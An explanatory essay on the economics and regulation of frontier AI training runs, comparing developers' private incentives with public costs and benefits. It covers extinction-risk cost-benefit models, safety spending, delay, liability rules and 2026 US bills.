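In its 2025 report for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI projected that the largest training clusters would cost about $200 billion by 2030 and that the amortised cost of developing a single model would be in the billions. The cluster price is close to 1% of American GDP, but Cotra's ceiling applies to the computation for one run, so spending would still be below it. On her own path, that spending would be $4 billion to $6 billion in 2030.

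Extending the 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 gives a higher amortised cost, about $15 billion at the start of 2030. If the ratio of capital cost to amortised cost were the same as GPT-4's, the capital cost would be about $300 billion.

Leading developers' revenue has grown faster than Epoch AI's projection assumed. The projection assumed that this revenue would continue to triple each year and pass hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned more than five times as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier.

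The supply of chips may be harder to keep on schedule. Epoch AI expected the largest run of 2030 to use 1,000 times as much computation as the leading models of 2025, while the world's installed AI computing capacity grew 2.3-fold a year, or 64-fold over five years. A leading run in 2025 used about 2.5% of that capacity while under way. If runs didn't get longer, the largest one in 2030 would use about 39%. Doubling its length would halve that share, but the developer would still need about a fifth of the world's leading AI chips for one model, and would have to outbid everyone who wanted them to serve customers.

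## When private and public interests in spending differ

A developer that outbids everyone else for a fifth of the world's AI chips may be spending the right amount for its shareholders but the wrong amount for everyone else. The company asks whether

rise in chance of success × developer's profit > cost

while a government acting for everyone should ask whether

rise in chance of success × everyone's net gain − rise in chance of disaster × harm > cost

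The net gain is the developer's profit plus customers' savings, minus rivals' lost profits and the part of replaced workers' wages that they don't earn back elsewhere.

### Three gaps between the two tests

A company will spend too little if most of the benefit goes to its customers. In the worked example, a successful American developer earns $0.5 trillion a year, but the United States gains $3.6 trillion a year if the people AI replaces find equally useful work. If rivals would build the same AI three years later anyway, having it early is worth $8.9 trillion to the country at a 5% discount rate. A training run that raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points is then worth $890 billion to the country. The company's own limit is $86 billion, so a $200 billion run could be well worth the money to the country even though no company should pay for it.

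Imitators also benefit, because they can copy what worked in a training run without paying the developer. *GATE* represents the developer's loss with an optional discount on research.

A company will spend too much if its profit would come mainly at its rivals' expense. Suppose two American companies are about to finish equally good models, and whichever launches first will win all the customers and the whole $863 billion prize. A company that expects to lose by a few days should be willing to pay almost $863 billion to launch a week earlier. The country would get human-level AI one week sooner, which is worth about $60 billion, but most of the prize would otherwise have gone to the other company. Companies are therefore likely to underspend when their rivals are years behind and overspend when the race is close.

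The third gap comes from harm to people who have no say in the decision. Even without a disaster, this harm can make a training run too expensive for the country. If none of the replaced workers found new work, the country's gain would fall to about $0.15 trillion a year. The run would then be worth only $37 billion to the country, but the company could still rationally pay $86 billion for it.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone

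Suppose the run has a 10% chance of producing human-level AI, and that such an AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the United States. The run then adds 0.1% to the chance of that disaster. American agencies commonly value preventing one death at $10 million or more, as the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* The 2020 census counted 331 million people, so the expected cost is

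0.001 × 331 million × $10 million ≈ $3.3 trillion

That is $10,000 per person. A founder who expects to make $1 billion from the run is also at risk of dying, but by this measure the risk costs the founder only $10,000, so self-interest does little to protect everyone else.

The gains might include lives saved by faster medical research. About 3.1 million Americans die each year. The table adds two possible medical benefits to the $890 billion economic gain, again assuming the run brings AI forward by three years.

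| If the run succeeds | Expected gain | Gain minus $3.3 trillion | Added risk at which gain equals harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic gain only | $0.9 trillion | −$2.4 trillion | 0.03% |
| Deaths also fall by a tenth, at $10 million each | $1.7 trillion | −$1.7 trillion | 0.05% |
| Deaths also fall by half, at $10 million each | $4.7 trillion | +$1.4 trillion | 0.14% |
| Deaths also fall by half, at $2.5 million each | $1.8 trillion | −$1.5 trillion | 0.06% |

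The last row takes into account that most people who die are old. A value of $10 million for a person with 40 years left is $250,000 a year, so ten extra years are worth $2.5 million. It is also very optimistic to assume that deaths halve as soon as the AI goes on sale, since new treatments take years to test.

The assumed probability matters even more. The break-even risks in the table differ by a factor of about five, while a reasonable person could put the real risk a hundred times higher or lower than 0.1%. In every row, the run passes at a risk of 0.001%, where the expected cost is $33 billion, and fails at 1%, where it is $33 trillion. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. But that estimate covers all AI, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate one run's share.

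The result also depends on what would happen without the run. If nobody else would ever build human-level AI, the economic gain alone would be worth $6.5 trillion. If a rival would take the same risk three years later, most of the 0.1% risk would exist even without the run.

The figure of $10 million per life comes from people's choices about small risks, such as how much extra pay they want for a slightly more dangerous job. It works reasonably well for a 0.1% risk, because most Americans could pay $10,000 over time to avoid it, but it makes little sense for certain death. Multiplying it by the US population gives $3,300 trillion, more than 100 times what the country produces in a year. The calculation also leaves out foreigners and future generations, although a disaster that killed all Americans would probably kill many people elsewhere.

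### Jones on growth and extinction

In an earlier paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth. In the simpler of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity. Society chooses how long to use it, and should stop when

value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk

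The left side is about 6 in the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. The right side is 10, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, the left side rises, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value and also appeared in Epoch AI's household calculation. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. Society should then use the AI for 40 years, until people consume 55 times as much, and accept a 33% total risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side is only 5 and society should never start.

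Jones's other model has a single risk of extinction at the moment society adopts the AI. Adoption makes sense if

(1 − risk) × well-being with AI > well-being without AI

With γ at 2, expected well-being is 325 in the model's units without AI, and about 342 if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 325 ÷ 342, or about 5%. Even infinite consumption would raise expected well-being only to 350, because the benefit of consumption has an upper limit at this γ. Halving the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years, raises expected well-being to 458. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case.

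| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

A 1% risk of extinction from a successful AI, as in the example above, is acceptable everywhere in this table but failed three of the four tests in the previous one. The results differ because Jones compares having AI with never having it, while the earlier example compares having it now with having it three years later, which is the choice a developer with close rivals faces.

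Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. With infinite consumption and γ at 3, a much lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 27% to 91%, because so many future people would live longer. This increase depends partly on a constant birth rate, which lets the population grow faster permanently. In a simpler example where the number of births each year is fixed, Jones finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50%.

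Jones calls the yearly risks in the first model "completely made up" and doesn't present the results as a verdict on AI. They are more useful for identifying why people disagree. Two people who agree about the danger can still reach opposite conclusions if they disagree about γ or about what AI will do for medicine.

Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) adds that a few unusually risk-tolerant people may make the decision. They might behave as if γ were 1 or less, while most of the people they endanger would choose 2 or 3. The paper also warns that γ describes how people spread consumption over time and may not describe how they feel about extinction.

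### How much to spend on safety

The 2025 paper assumes that somebody will build advanced AI and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. For small amounts, the best share of GDP to spend each year is roughly

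value of the lives at risk − 1 ÷ (effectiveness × years)

where the first term is a multiple of one year's GDP. In ten years' time, the remaining life of a typical 40-year-old will be worth about 120 years of consumption in today's terms. Multiplying by the removable risk of 0.5% gives 0.6. The second term is 1 ÷ (0.5 × 10), or 0.2, which leaves 40% of GDP. The approximation fails for a share this large, and the exact answer is 15.8%, or about $4.8 trillion a year for the United States. This would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

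Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, including risks from 0% to 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1%, or about $305 billion a year, in 65% of the runs. These results don't count future generations. Valuing one future generation the size of today's population raises the main result to 29.5%.

In a third of the runs, no safety spending was worthwhile, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. If the risk is only 0.1% and the other assumptions stay the same, a dollar of safety work yields about 30 cents of benefit, so the best amount is zero. The $3.3 trillion cost in the earlier example remains even when safety spending isn't justified, because cancelling a training run removes all the risk it would have added, while safety research removes only part of it.

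The weakest assumption is about how effective the spending would be, because nobody knows what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve. There may not be enough qualified researchers to spend it well. The case for spending more than today is much stronger than the case for spending any particular share of GDP.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about catastrophes in general, arguing that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on prevention. They think a democratic government should not base its policy on the enormous number of possible future people, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

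### The cost of delay

Those who oppose delaying human-level AI reply that waiting also leads to deaths. About 62 million people die worldwide each year. If AI would halve that number, a year's delay would mean 31 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or about 0.4% of humanity. On a simple count of people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would have to lower it by about 0.04 points.

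Jones's second model gives a similar answer. With γ at 2, a risk of 5% and AI that halves deaths, waiting a year makes sense if it lowers the risk below about 4.4%. If AI brings only faster growth, the threshold is about 4.9%. The argument against delay therefore depends mostly on AI's medical benefits, and it weakens if narrower, less dangerous AI could provide most of them.

It is a good argument against a pause in which nobody makes AI safer, but much less convincing against a delay that gives researchers time to fix a known problem, since a fall from 5% to 4.4% is modest. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk stops falling. *'The AI Dilemma'*, a post on an effective altruism forum, extended the model to include pauses. According to an August 2025 correction, the original code had missed some of the best choices, and the new code favoured a pause in some cases.

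### Objections to making the trade at all

Other critics think nobody should weigh extinction against economic growth. Cost-benefit analysis usually assumes that the winners could compensate the losers, but extinction would leave nobody to compensate. Most of the people at risk would also never have agreed to the risk. Jones's models treat a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Jones notes that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

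The objection about consent is strongest when a private company makes the choice, because its calculation leaves out nearly everyone at risk. A legislature has a better claim to decide for its own citizens, though not for foreigners. But a rule against adding any risk would be hard to follow, because it could forbid a training run that would probably save thousands of lives and add a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster. Someone who rejects Jones's figures still has to say which risks are too small to matter.

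### Liability

Liability law could make a company count some of the harm it now ignores:

limit = rise in chance of success × prize − rise in chance of disaster × damages paid

If the run in the worked example has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of damage, full liability lowers the company's limit from $86 billion to $84 billion. But a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth. If the possible damage is $5 trillion, a 1% chance of it is an expected harm of $50 billion, but a company worth $1 trillion would count only $10 billion of that, and a start-up worth $20 billion would count only $0.2 billion. Liability may therefore restrain the companies with the fewest assets least, unless the law also requires insurance. It also does almost nothing to discourage companies from risking extinction, because no one would survive to sue them.

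The Trump administration favours using existing liability law over writing new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent supports this approach, but that legal experts doubt existing laws are strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or whether the developer or the customer pays when an AI agent causes harm.

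Members of Congress have proposed clearer liability rules. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 RISE Act would instead protect developers from some lawsuits if they disclosed more about their models (VentureBeat 2025, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*).

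The strictest proposal is a model bill for state legislatures, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make the largest developers liable for catastrophes even if they had been careful. A catastrophe would include 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. Developers couldn't use contracts to pass the cost to customers. But passive investors would not be liable, so a company's own wealth and insurance would still limit what victims could recover.

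### Taxes, subsidies and required safety work

A government can tax a risk before any harm occurs. If regulators believed a run added a 0.001% chance of killing all Americans, they could charge $33 billion, which would leave the company willing to pay up to $53 billion for the run itself. At 0.1%, the charge would be $3.3 trillion, which would amount to a ban. However, regulators would have to estimate the risk of each run, and a tenfold error would change the tax tenfold.

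Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the money on safety research. Such a tax is easier to collect but would also fall on chips that do harmless work. It also might not slow training much. On the earlier curve, the best total budget stays at $37 billion whatever computation costs. A tax that doubled the price of computation would therefore halve the amount used in the training run but lower the run's chance of success by only 3 percentage points.

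Subsidies address the opposite problem, where a company won't fund a run that would benefit the public. If a safe run costs $100 billion and the company would pay at most $86 billion, a $14 billion grant would be enough for the run to go ahead, and the public would gain much more than the grant cost. But the government might pay for runs that companies would have done anyway, and a subsidy for a dangerous run would make matters worse.

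A government could also require companies to spend more on safety. In the catastrophe example, $10 billion of safety work would be worth its cost to the country if it lowered the added risk by at least 0.0003 percentage points. The company would gain nothing from this unless customers, insurers or the law rewarded it. A required budget is easy to check but doesn't guarantee useful research, so most proposals are for tests or outside reviews instead. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the White House has given leading developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors.

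Three bills were before Congress in early December, and none is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Its July version included fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation of an emergency order, according to her office's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). A year of fines at that rate for one violation would total $3.65 billion, less than half a percent of the prize in the worked example, so the criminal penalties for deliberate violations would probably matter more.

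The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would also include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules.

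Regulators could even limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources it uses to develop them. Such a limit would work even if the company couldn't afford to pay damages or was so eager to win that it would pay any tax. But most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the cost of the largest training run keeps doubling every year, it will nearly triple in that time.
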